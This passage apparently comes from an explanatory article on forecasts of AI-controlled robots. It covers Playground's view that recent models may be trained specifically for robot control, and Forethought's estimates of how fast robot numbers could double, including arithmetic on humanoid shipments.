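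Playground suspects that those companies have begun training their models specifically for robot use. Language models that are better at coding usually control robots better too, but GPT-6.2 Astra controls them far better than its coding scores predict. If Playground is right, the recent gains didn't come automatically from general progress in AI. It acknowledges that public results can't settle whether it is.

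Forecasts of competence also don't cover how many robots there will be. Forethought estimates that once AI controls robots as well as people control their bodies, the number of robots could at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. American factories produce goods worth about half the value of their own equipment and buildings each year, so by one of Forethought's calculations they would take about two years to reproduce themselves. Better management by AI might shorten that to a year or less.

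This estimate assumes that AI has already mastered control, so it doesn't show how long that will take, but it does suggest a further delay afterward. If Forethought's figure of one doubling a year applied to humanoids, going from the roughly 15,000 that manufacturers shipped in 2025 to 15 million would take ten doublings, or ten years. Forethought expects growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the same increase would take about five and a half years. Converting car factories, as *AI 2027* imagines, could speed up production in the early years, because the buildings and many of the machines already exist.
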